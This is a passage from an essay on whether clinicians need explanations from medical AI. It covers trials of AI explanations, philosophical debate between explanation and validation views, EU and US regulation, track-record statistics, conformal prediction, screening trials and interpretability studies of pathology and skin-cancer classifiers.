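Spitzer and colleagues reported the most favourable result for written reasoning. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The other three each received a different type of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

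The radiologists who received step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. They were also 7.2 points more accurate than the group with a single diagnosis and 9.7 points more accurate than the group with a list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures for how often radiologists gave the model's diagnosis as their own support this only in part:

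| GPT-4's output | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses much less often when they received step-by-step reasoning than when they received the list of diagnoses. But they resisted wrong diagnoses just as well when they received a single diagnosis with hardly any explanation. They also don't seem to have judged the diagnosis by its explanation, since they accepted right diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step reasoning was incorrect than when it was correct.

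Part of the benefit came from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 75% when it gave a single diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis when it gave a list. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. They argue that this also removes the cases where AI support made the most difference, and the advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for correctness that used all the cases. With only 20 cases, four of which GPT-4 got wrong when reasoning step by step, the trial is too small to settle whether the explanation itself helped.

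GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any of the four groups. The radiologists would have scored higher by copying its step-by-step answers, so the combination did not succeed by Fok and Weld's standard.

The list of five diagnoses did surprisingly badly, given that doctors learn to consider several. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of named options looks complete, so radiologists stop looking for a diagnosis that isn't on it. If so, a list of pneumonia, heart failure and three other conditions could make an emergency clinician less likely to think of a sixth.

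### Who answers first

The order of the human's and the AI's answers may also matter, although the accuracy of final answers did not differ significantly between the two orders in the dermatology trial. Half the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's from the start. Everyone then gave a second, final answer.

Whether the AI answered first seemed to affect how people used its advice. Xu and colleagues counted participants as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19.0 percentage points higher when the AI answered first. The increase among lay people was smaller and not statistically significant. The measure is crude, because a physician who finds the task very hard will also miss the cases the AI gets wrong, without deferring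 to it. But the groups were randomly assigned, so difficulty alone should not produce a difference between them.

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, but Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors received them before forming a hypothesis and made little difference afterwards. The two are compatible because advice that comes first has more influence, which helps if the advice is right but does harm if it is wrong.

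Answering before seeing the system's answer also helps a clinician who wants a second opinion. A clinician who reads "pneumonia" first may see pneumonia in the shadow. If they have already written down "probably fluid", they can treat the system's answer as a disagreement to investigate.

### Claims that a clinician can check

Some of the remaining differences between trials probably come from the content of the explanations. A heatmap contains no statement about the patient, so participants in Jabbour's trial had to work out for themselves what a highlighted bone implied. The written explanations for moles did contain such statements, but lay people could not judge how much asymmetry is too much. In the trial by Kayser and colleagues, the text named a finding and often its location, and the heatmap marked an area. Participants may have done better with both because they could compare them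 and look at the right part of the film.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the image they were reading than with explanations based on typical examples. The radiologists seem not to have noticed much of the explanations' influence, so asking clinicians which explanations help them is not a good way to find out.

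More direct evidence comes from outside medicine. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that made claims about data, with citations that opened the steps and results behind each claim. People rated wrong claims as less accurate with these citations than with the program's code or with no explanation. They tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. A useful explanation should produce this pattern, but the written explanations in the medical trials mostly did not.

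A hospital system could similarly link the claim "the white cell count has doubled since Tuesday" to the two laboratory results. The clinician could then confirm it in seconds, but would still have to judge whether a rising count favours pneumonia over the other possible causes.

### Better decisions without faithful explanations

An explanation can improve decisions in a trial without revealing how the model works. In the dermatology trial, one model made the diagnoses and a different one, GPT-4V, wrote the explanations. GPT-4V received each diagnosis, right or wrong, with instructions to justify it, so its text could match the first model's reasoning only by luck. Yet these explanations improved lay people's overall accuracy more than any other display.

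An explanation can improve a clinician's decisions by persuading them to follow an AI that is usually right. It can also help by pointing out a finding the clinician had overlooked, whether or not the model used it. Both can happen even if the explanation misstates how the model reached its decision, so the accuracy of the final decisions can't show whether the explanation is faithful.

The reverse also happens. The heatmaps in Jabbour's trial correctly exposed what was wrong with the biased models, and the clinicians' decisions hardly improved.

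## Whether a track record can replace reasons

A clinician who cannot trust a system's reasons can still ask how often it has been right. Patients take many drugs on no better basis. Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether a track record is enough. The answer affects whether hospitals should press vendors for better explanations or better tests.

### Two views of what a clinician needs

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, distinguishes two positions on when a clinician may use the output of an opaque system. On the *Explanation View*, a clinician is justified only if an explanation lets them understand why the system produced the output. On the *Validation View*, a clinician is justified if the system has passed the kind of tests that medicine uses to establish that drugs and devices are safe and reliable.

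The Explanation View states something a clinician must have, while the Validation View states something that is enough. They conflict only over a system that has passed its tests but cannot explain its answers. The argument for the Validation View runs as follows:

1. Clinicians are justified in using a drug that has done well in good trials, even if nobody knows how it works.
2. An AI system that has passed equally demanding tests does not differ from such a drug in any way that matters.
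3. So clinicians are justified in using the system's output without an explanation.

Holm defends the Explanation View, with an argument about how doctors and patients should make decisions:

1. A good medical decision combines the best evidence with the clinician's expertise and the patient's values.
2. To combine them, the clinician and the patient have to discuss why one option suits this patient better than another.
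3. A bare output does not tell them why, however well tested the system is.
4. So for decisions of this kind, validation is not enough, and the clinician needs an explanation.

Holm borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The clinician can tell her that the system is very accurate and what side effects to expect, but not why this operation is likely to work better than the alternatives. Holm accepts that a clinician may sometimes defer to a system just because it is accurate, and objects only when doctor and patient should share the decision.

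The last step is weak. The woman needs to know why the operation would be good for her, which depends on facts about her cancer and how similar patients have fared. An account of the system's computation might include those facts, but the clinician can also get them elsewhere. The Explanation View also sets a high standard for the explanation. A heatmap or a paragraph that misdescribes the computation doesn't let anyone understand why the system produced its output, so it cannot justify the clinician.

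Holm answers that a simplified account can still explain. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, yet it explains why a heated tyre gains pressure. But physicists have measured where the law holds and how large its errors are. Holm concedes that explanation methods still have to reach that standard. The heatmaps and written reasons that researchers have tested so far fall well short of it.

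### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and how lithium steadies a patient's mood is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London used both examples in 2019 to argue that accuracy matters more than explainability in medical AI. *"Just" accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) disagrees with London but summarizes his argument fairly. On his view, many medical decisions rest on observed results without a theory of what produces those results, so it would be inconsistent to demand such a theory from software.

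London's side also has a more aggressive argument from the history of medicine, where convincing explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, an operation that removes far more than the tumour, on the plausible theory that taking out more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. If hospitals choose a less accurate system because people can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed. London called a blanket preference for understandable systems a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) replies to that charge.

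These examples support the first premise of the Validation View well, but they give less support to the second, that a tested AI system is like a tested drug. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, whereas a network's input depends on the scanner, the staff who position the patient and the local mix of diseases, and the vendor can replace the network overnight with an update. Drug trials also assign treatment at random, and very few AI devices have gone through a trial of any kind. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) reports a similar objection, that the evidence for an AI system's performance is more likely to be confounded by hidden causes than the evidence for a drug.

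London's own position allows for much of this. It requires tests of the specific decision the system will support, in conditions like those of real use, and the asthma rule would have failed such a test.

### Believing a result and acting on it

Most defences of the Validation View rest on the idea that a belief can be justified by the process that produced it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this idea to medical software under the name *computational reliabilism*. In their example, a program calculates chemotherapy doses, and staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the program gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

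The evidence for reliability comes from four sources. Developers can compare the program's results with known solutions and experimental data. They can check whether a result still holds when they change the model or is an accident of how they built it. They can look at past successes and failures with such programs, and they can ask experts to judge the results.

Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on explanation programs, because these programs are themselves opaque. A clinician who receives a heatmap needs a reason to believe that it describes the network, and a third program that explained the second would have the same problem. The only obvious way out is to test how often the explanations are right, so explanations need a track record too. This argument seems correct, and it makes the two views less different than they first appear.

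But Durán and Jongsma accept only part of the Validation View. They hold that a reliable process justifies a clinician in *believing* a result, which is necessary but not sufficient for *acting* on it. Suppose an algorithm reliably warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of a bloodstream infection. Two doctors who believe the warning and put safety first could still act differently. One might give antibiotics at once because an infection could kill the baby, while the other might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) also stress this gap between belief and action in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, and still see reasons to fear such algorithms.

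The clinician treating the 68-year-old man with the cough faces the same choice. Even a clinician who fully accepted the system's reading would have to consider how ill he is, whether he is allergic to the usual drugs and how much harm a few hours' delay could do. Clinicians can weigh all of this without an explanation of the network. Durán and Jongsma make the same reply to worries about patient autonomy. They argue that the physician has to explain what the treatment options mean for the patient, not how the algorithm ranked them.

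### Doctors misreport their reasons too

If people cannot give a true account of their own decisions either, it seems unfair to demand one from software. The evidence about people goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which reviewed many psychology experiments. In one, by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions and shifted towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion, unaware that it had changed.

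Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. They argued that people explaining a decision infer a plausible cause, much as an observer would. The explanation is correct when the real cause was noticeable and is something people expect to have an effect. On this account, a doctor would correctly report that a high fever influenced a diagnosis, but might miss the effect of a colleague's remark in the corridor. Critics have disputed the general conclusion, and a reanalysis of one of the experiments found evidence that people did have access to their reasons.

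In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 30 British family physicians made prescribing decisions and rated how much each piece of information had influenced them. Their ratings resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not the pattern of what their decisions depended on, which the researchers worked out statistically. An earlier thesis, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995), found that doctors tended to overrate the importance of certain pieces of information.

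John Zerilli and colleagues drew the consequence in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). Human decisions are opaque, people accept them with a few sentences of justification, and regulators who demand a view of an algorithm's inner workings are applying a double standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets the reasoning out as two premises and a conclusion:

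1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to be concerned that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. So that concern is a mistake.

Critics have attacked both premises. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, disputes the first. When people give a reason, they often feel bound by it afterwards. A radiologist who tells a colleague "I call it pneumonia when the edge is blurred" will tend to apply that rule to the next film and expect criticism if they don't. Even if the statement described the first decision poorly, it becomes a better guide to later ones. A program that computes explanations for a separate network does not change how that network decides. Peters claims only that feeling bound by stated reasons makes human decisions more transparent in some cases. The argument applies less clearly to a language model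 whose own earlier text is part of its input, since that text can influence its later answers, though only within the same conversation.

Peters also mentions a reply by Maclure, who points out that institutions check human decisions. A judge's private motives may be obscure, but rules of evidence and appeal courts limit the damage they can do. Second opinions and case conferences serve a similar purpose in hospitals.

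Hill disputes the second premise, arguing that human opacity is stable and similar from person to person because human minds developed slowly and in similar conditions. AI systems differ in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly. Hill's main illustration is the fear that an AI might destroy humanity. The point also applies in hospitals, where one radiologist's mistakes are a fair guide to another's but not to a neural network's.

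This is the best of the replies, but it doesn't help the Explanation View much. Hill notes that a plausible explanation can hide a dangerous process. If AI fails in unfamiliar ways that its explanations may not reveal, it makes sense to test it more thoroughly than a human expert and to have some way of looking inside the system. The double standard argument shows that a fluent paragraph of reasons is a poor standard for either doctors or machines, but it doesn't show that AI needs no special scrutiny.

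### Reasons that a patient can contest

A patient can reasonably ask for more than accuracy when a decision goes against them. Rueda and colleagues develop this objection with the example of liver transplants. Most countries give priority to the patient most likely to die without a transplant, as estimated by a score based on three blood measurements. The United Kingdom uses a formula with 28 variables, seven of them about the donor, to estimate who will benefit most. This formula is harder to follow, but each variable still has a known weight. Neural networks can predict the survival of a transplanted liver more accurately than such formulas, but they don't show how much each variable counted.

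A patient who loses a place on the list may die, and has a strong claim to know why. Even if the developers removed occupation and ethnicity from the data, the network could reconstruct them from a combination of clinical variables. Nobody could then rule out that the patient lost the place for an irrelevant reason. Rueda and colleagues argue that a fair procedure needs accountability, transparency and protection against bias as well as good results.

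The objection is strongest where one patient's gain is another's loss. Rueda and colleagues find an opaque system less troubling if it only decides who gets a bed first and everyone eventually gets one. They also cite citizens' juries in which most jurors preferred accuracy to explainability for allocating kidneys, although they valued explainability more in criminal justice. The man with pneumonia is not competing with anyone, so his claim to an explanation is weaker.

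An explanation computed from outside the system would meet the demand only if it were faithful. Otherwise, the rejected patient might be contesting a reason that had no part in the decision. Freyer and colleagues describe a proposal by Ploug and Søren Holm to require *contestability* instead, which means giving people enough information about the system's data, possible biases, performance and role in the decision to challenge it. Most of that is information about testing. Of the 44 ethics papers Freyer and colleagues reviewed, 27 rejected a general requirement of explainability and 17 supported one.

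### What the law asks for

In the European Union, Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must include the system's accuracy and known limits. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system can understand what it can and cannot do, guard against automation bias and override the system. Neither article prescribes a method, and a developer might meet much of what they require with good performance data, though Freyer and colleagues read them as requiring explainable AI.

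Neither article applies to medical devices yet. An amending regulation took effect in July 2026 and postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) also lists a relief mechanism for particular sectors among the changes, so the duties for medical devices may still become lighter.

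Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to an explanation of its main elements and of the AI system's role in it. *The Right to Explanation in AI* (Noë, Bouhouita-Guermech and Zawati, 2025) quotes the wording, which limits the right to systems listed in Annex III. That annex includes emergency triage software but not systems that count as high-risk only because they are medical devices, so the right would not normally cover the pneumonia classifier. Noë and colleagues doubt that rights of this kind achieve much, and fear that they will either burden physicians or be an empty gesture.

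EU data protection law contains a separate right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22, which concerned an Austrian customer who could not get a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the company must explain in intelligible terms which personal data it used and how. A complex formula is not enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. The right concerns automated decisions, so it does not normally cover a diagnosis that a clinician makes with a system's help, though it might come closer to applying if the clinician always followed the system.

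By contrast, US law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it, according to Faegre Drinker's (2026) summary of the statute. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of the exemption. The FDA recommends a plain description of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, along with relevant facts about the patient and what remains unknown, according to the National Law Review.

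A developer can make the basis of its recommendations reviewable or submit its software to the FDA as a device, which is something like a choice between Holm's two views. The pneumonia classifier's developer does not have this choice, because the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. Even a program that read only text might not qualify for the exemption if it were used in an emergency department at night. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA thinks clinicians may be unable to review the basis of a time-critical recommendation, though the agency has not defined "time-critical".

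### One figure for a thousand patients

The Validation View makes a claim about individual decisions, but a validation study produces an average. Suppose a system reads 1,000 test cases, of which 950 are of a common kind and 50 are of a rare kind. It is right on 97% of the common cases and 57% of the rare ones. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 57% = 95%

The vendor can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, but no patient has exactly a 95% chance of a correct answer. The chance is higher for patients with the common kind of case and only a little better than a coin toss for patients with the rare kind.

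Reporting the two rates separately would help, but 50 cases are too few to measure the second one well. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 50) ≈ 0.14

so the true rate for rare cases could lie anywhere between about 43% and 71%. The margin for the overall figure is only 1.4 percentage points, which makes the record look much more precise than it is where precision matters. Narrowing the margin for rare cases to five points would take about 380 of them, and therefore a test set of roughly 7,500 cases.

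The average can also hide a change for the worse. If an update raised accuracy on common cases to 98.1% and lowered it on rare cases to 37%, the overall figure would still be 95%.

### Choosing the comparison group

The obvious remedy is to look at the system's record on patients like this one. But the man in the emergency department belongs to many groups at once, and each has its own rate. With invented figures, his hospital's record might look like this:

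| Comparison group | Cases | Correct | Accuracy | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chest films | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | 93% to 96% |
| Films from a portable machine | 200 | 180 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| Portable films with a faint shadow | 50 | 40 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| The same, in patients with known heart failure | 12 | 8 | 67% | 39% to 86% |

The cases in each row resemble him more closely than those in the row above, but there are fewer of them. If the clinician kept adding details, the group would eventually contain only him, and there would be no record. Philosophers and statisticians call this the *reference class problem*, and it has no general solution. In practice, the third row is probably the most useful, because its rate differs clearly from the overall rate and is still based on enough cases to be informative.

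Choosing the right part of the track record requires knowing which features affect the system's accuracy. Age and heart failure are easy to think of, but nobody would think to sort films by the marker in the corner unless they already suspected that the network used it. Using the track record therefore sometimes requires knowing what the system relies on, which the record was supposed to make unnecessary.

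### Moving to another hospital

A track record from one hospital may not hold at another, even if the system and the quality of the X-rays stay the same. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of pneumonias and correctly clears 90% of patients without pneumonia. In an emergency department where 30% of the patients it examines have pneumonia, 79% of its alerts will be right, compared with only 32% in a clinic where 5% have it.

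The system often does worse in other ways too. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, built by the health-records company Epic to warn of sepsis. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. At the threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

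Kamran and colleagues (2024) studied the question again at the same university in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Using only predictions from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, they measured an AUC of 0.62. When they also left out predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness, the model did no better than chance. A validation study that counted every prediction would therefore have credited the model with detecting illness that clinicians had already recognised.

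Yet the same company's alert did some good elsewhere. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with about 600 patients in an emergency department in Cleveland, where the alert went to both doctors and pharmacists. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group, and spent more days alive and out of hospital. A weak predictor may still be useful if it prompts busy staff to act sooner. Accuracy measured at another hospital can therefore make a system look more or less useful than it will be, so testing needs to include how staff respond to it.

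### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even if the test cases perfectly matched the hospital's patients, a problem that D'Amour and colleagues call *underspecification* would remain. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), they trained networks several times on the same data, changing only details such as the random numbers used to start training. The networks scored nearly the same on ordinary test cases, but they had learned different ways of reaching that score, and their performance differed on unfamiliar data.

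One of the medical examples concerned diabetic eye disease. The networks performed almost equally well on photographs from the types of camera in the training data, but their performance varied much more on photographs from a new type of camera. Because their results on the usual test were nearly the same, that test could not be used to predict which network would work well with the new camera.

A track record therefore belongs to one trained network. If the vendor retrains the network on the same data by the same method, the new version may match the old one on every published figure and still fail on the hospital's portable machine. Durán and Jongsma count a history of success with earlier versions as evidence of reliability, but it is weaker evidence for a retrained network than the success of earlier batches is for a new batch of a drug.

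### Sets of diagnoses with a guaranteed hit rate

Some statisticians have looked for guarantees that hold for any system, however opaque. *Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a set of possible diagnoses that will include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For a system that divides its probability among several diagnoses, it works like this:

1. The hospital collects 99 past films that played no part in training and for which it has a reference standard.
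2. For each film, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the correct diagnosis. If the system gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.70, the score is 0.30. High scores mean bad misses.
3. It sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. Suppose this is 0.80.
4. For a new film, it includes every diagnosis whose score would be 0.80 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.20.

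If the system gives the man's film 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.30 for heart failure, 0.10 for no disease and 0.05 for a collapsed lung, the set is "pneumonia or heart failure". The set might contain only one diagnosis for a clear film and three or four for a very unclear one.

The guarantee assumes that the new film comes from the same source as the other 99 and that nothing sets it apart. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of taking one of the first 90, in which case the set contains the correct diagnosis. For *n* past films and an acceptable miss rate α, the hospital uses the score in place (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff. The guarantee does not depend on how the network works or whether its probabilities make sense, although a bad network produces large sets.

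But the 90% is again an average over patients. Suppose 95% of cases are common, and the set contains the correct diagnosis for 92% of the common cases and 52% of the rare ones. The average is then 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%, but nearly half of the patients with rare conditions get a set that omits the correct diagnosis. The guarantee also averages over the hospital's choice of past films. With only 99 films, a particular hospital's rate could easily be 85% or 95%.

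Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*, proved that, without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee a 90% chance of being right for each patient, given everything known about that patient. They considered predictions of a number, such as a blood pressure, for patients whose features vary continuously, so that no two are exactly alike. A method that met this guarantee for every possible population would have to give ranges that are infinitely wide on average. This is because the hospital has no earlier cases identical to the patient, and its other cases carry no information about this one unless it assumes that similar patients have similar outcomes.

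A more modest promise would cover every group that makes up at least 5% of the patients, without anyone having to name the groups. A hospital could keep it by cutting the overall miss rate from 10% to 0.5%, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most a tenth of its members. Barber and colleagues show that no method can do much better than this crude solution, which tends to produce ranges too wide to be useful.

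The hospital can also obtain a 90% guarantee for a group that it names in advance, such as portable films, by calibrating separately on that group. It still has to decide which groups to choose. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the next film no longer comes from the same source as the past ones, so the original guarantee lapses without any warning on the screen.

### Testing on the hospital's own patients

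The most direct way to deal with differences between hospitals is to test the system where staff will use it. A hospital can have the software read every film for a few months without showing anyone the results, then compare its answers with a careful reference standard. Radiologists need to check a random sample of the films the system classified as normal, as well as the ones it flagged, or the hospital will not find out what the system missed.

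With 400 films and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about three percentage points. That is small enough to detect a failure like the sepsis model's, but the sample is too small to judge rare cases. If they make up 5% of the films, there will be only 20 of them, and the margin will be more than 20 points. The hospital should therefore deliberately collect difficult cases and report them separately. It should also repeat the test after every update and whenever it starts using a new machine.

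### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain when a case looks unlike anything in its training data, and return the case to the clinician. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with 95% accuracy, suppose the system declines 100 cases, made up of 40 of the 50 rare ones and 60 common ones it didn't need to decline. Its accuracy on the remaining 900 is 96.6%, a small gain for declining a tenth of the cases. But the average again understates the benefit, because the number of patients with rare conditions who receive an answer little better than a coin toss falls from 50 to ten.

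Unfamiliar cases are hard to recognise. A network's confidence is a poor guide because networks are often confident about images unlike any in their training data. Separate detectors can compare a new image with the training data, but they are better at noticing a different scanner than a rare disease on an otherwise normal film. When the system abstains, a clinician who is unsure about a faint shadow at night must still decide alone, though they at least avoid false reassurance.

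### Showing the record on similar cases

Clinicians usually learn only a system's overall accuracy. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Nikolos Gurney and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of presenting an AI's performance. Telling participants the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing them how it had performed on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong.

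The participants who decided better did not report understanding the system any better. This supports the Validation View, because they used a relevant part of the track record well without any account of how the system worked. Written explanations, by contrast, tended to make wrong answers more persuasive.

For the man's film, the screen might show "On 50 portable films with a faint shadow, this system was right 40 times." The clinician would then know that the usual 95% does not apply. Somebody still has to decide which films count as similar. If a program does this by comparing the network's internal representations of the films, it may group them by scanner instead of by disease. That could help if the scanner determines the network's errors, but the clinician should know what the program compared.

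### Trials with patients

A randomised trial comes closest to the standard medicine uses to judge drugs. It compares patients whose clinicians had the system with patients whose clinicians did not, so it measures how patients fare when clinicians work with the system. The best example so far is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening that randomised almost 106,000 women.

In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. Radiologists made the final decisions in both groups.

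| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of women recalled who turned out not to have cancer, among all screened | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. Finding more cancers at screening is not a benefit in itself, because some of them might never have caused harm. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the more important result, the rate of interval cancers, in *The Lancet*. These are cancers found between screening rounds, including those the first screening missed. The trial met its main aim of showing that AI did not increase them. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial does not show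 that AI prevents interval cancers.

Nobody had to explain the network's scores to obtain this result. It is about as good a case for the Validation View as exists in medical AI, but the trial tested one product in one country's screening programme, with mostly experienced radiologists, and it has not measured deaths. It supports using that system in that way. It did not test letting the AI clear low-risk mammograms without any radiologist.

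A woman who takes part in such a programme cannot learn from the trial whether the system has misjudged her own mammogram. But two radiologists could not have ruled out a mistake in her case either, and the trial gives her reason to think she is at least as well off with the AI. The clinician with the chest film needs a similar comparison of how patients fare when an emergency doctor decides at night with and without the system's help.

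## Looking inside the model, and building models whose reasons can be checked

A trial or a track record can show that a system works without showing what its answers are based on. Heatmaps and written reasons are meant to show this, but they often misdescribe the computation. Researchers can instead study the network itself, or build a system whose stated reasons are steps in its computation.

### Finding, naming and testing an internal feature

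A neural network represents an image internally as a long list of numbers. Each number usually responds to several unrelated patterns, so researchers look for *internal features*, combinations of these numbers that each respond to one pattern.

*Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, June 2026) is a well-documented medical example. It examines Virchow2, a network that turns each small patch of a microscope image of tissue into 1,280 numbers, which other programs use for tasks such as detecting tumours.

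To find the features, the researchers trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that describes the 1,280 numbers in terms of 40,960 possible features. For each patch, it keeps the 30 strongest features, sets the rest to zero and tries to rebuild the original numbers:

*c* = the 30 largest entries of *W*₁*z*, with all other entries set to 0

*ẑ* = *W*₂*c*

Here *z* is the original list and *ẑ* the rebuilt one. Training on more than 120 million patches adjusted the tables of weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ to bring *ẑ* as close to *z* as possible. Since the autoencoder can use only 30 features per patch, it rebuilds the lists most accurately when each feature captures a pattern that recurs in many patches.

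Two pathologists then named the features. They looked at the patches that activated a feature most strongly and described what these had in common, such as dense clusters of lymphocytes, a type of immune cell. For subtler features, an image generator redrew a patch several times, strengthening the feature slightly each time, and the pathologists described what changed.

The researchers tested the features in a program that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the program's output, then switched features off in order of contribution by setting them to zero. Switching off just five changed the answer from "tumour" to "normal" in over 80% of the 1,000 images they tested. The most influential feature responded to sheets of large cancer cells with enlarged nuclei, which is what a pathologist would look for.

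This is much better evidence than a heatmap, because the researchers changed something inside the computation and observed the effect. It shows that the features mattered, but their names could still be wrong, since the names depend on the pathologists' judgement and on the image generator.

Kim and colleagues also used the features to disable a shortcut. They trained a classifier on images in which folds in the tissue, an accident of slide preparation, appeared with normal samples. It detected 99% of tumours in similar images but only 61% when the folds appeared with tumours instead. Switching off five features that responded to folds raised the 61% to 95% without retraining. The researchers had planted the shortcut, so they knew which features to look for. If nobody suspected a shortcut, someone would first have to notice it among about 10,000 regularly active features.

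### Altering photographs of skin

Researchers can also find out what a network responds to by changing the image and having physicians describe what changed. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues did this with five skin cancer classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023). Two of the classifiers were smartphone apps, and a later version of a third was approved for use in Europe.

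For each classifier, the researchers trained image generators to produce two realistic variants of a photograph, one that the classifier would label benign and one it would label malignant. The training allowed only changes that pushed the classifier's output in the intended direction. Without knowing which variant was which, two dermatologists chose the one that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. They did this for thousands of images, so the result describes each classifier's general behavior.

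All five classifiers relied partly on sound evidence. The variants differed most often in how dark the mole was, and the darker one was nearly always the malignant one, as a dermatologist would expect. But hair, grooves, brown spots and a pink tint in the surrounding skin also affected the output, and some of these pushed one classifier towards "benign" and another towards "malignant". One app wrongly classified a harmless mole as melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves.

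The researchers tested the effect of the pink tint by shifting the colour of 20,260 images. Making the images pinker shifted one classifier's output towards benign and another's towards malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. The tint probably reflects lighting or camera settings, so the same mole could get a different result if photographed under different conditions.

A heatmap would probably have missed this. Su-In Lee, who co-led the work, explains in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that heatmaps cannot capture attributes that overlap and differ only in texture or tone.

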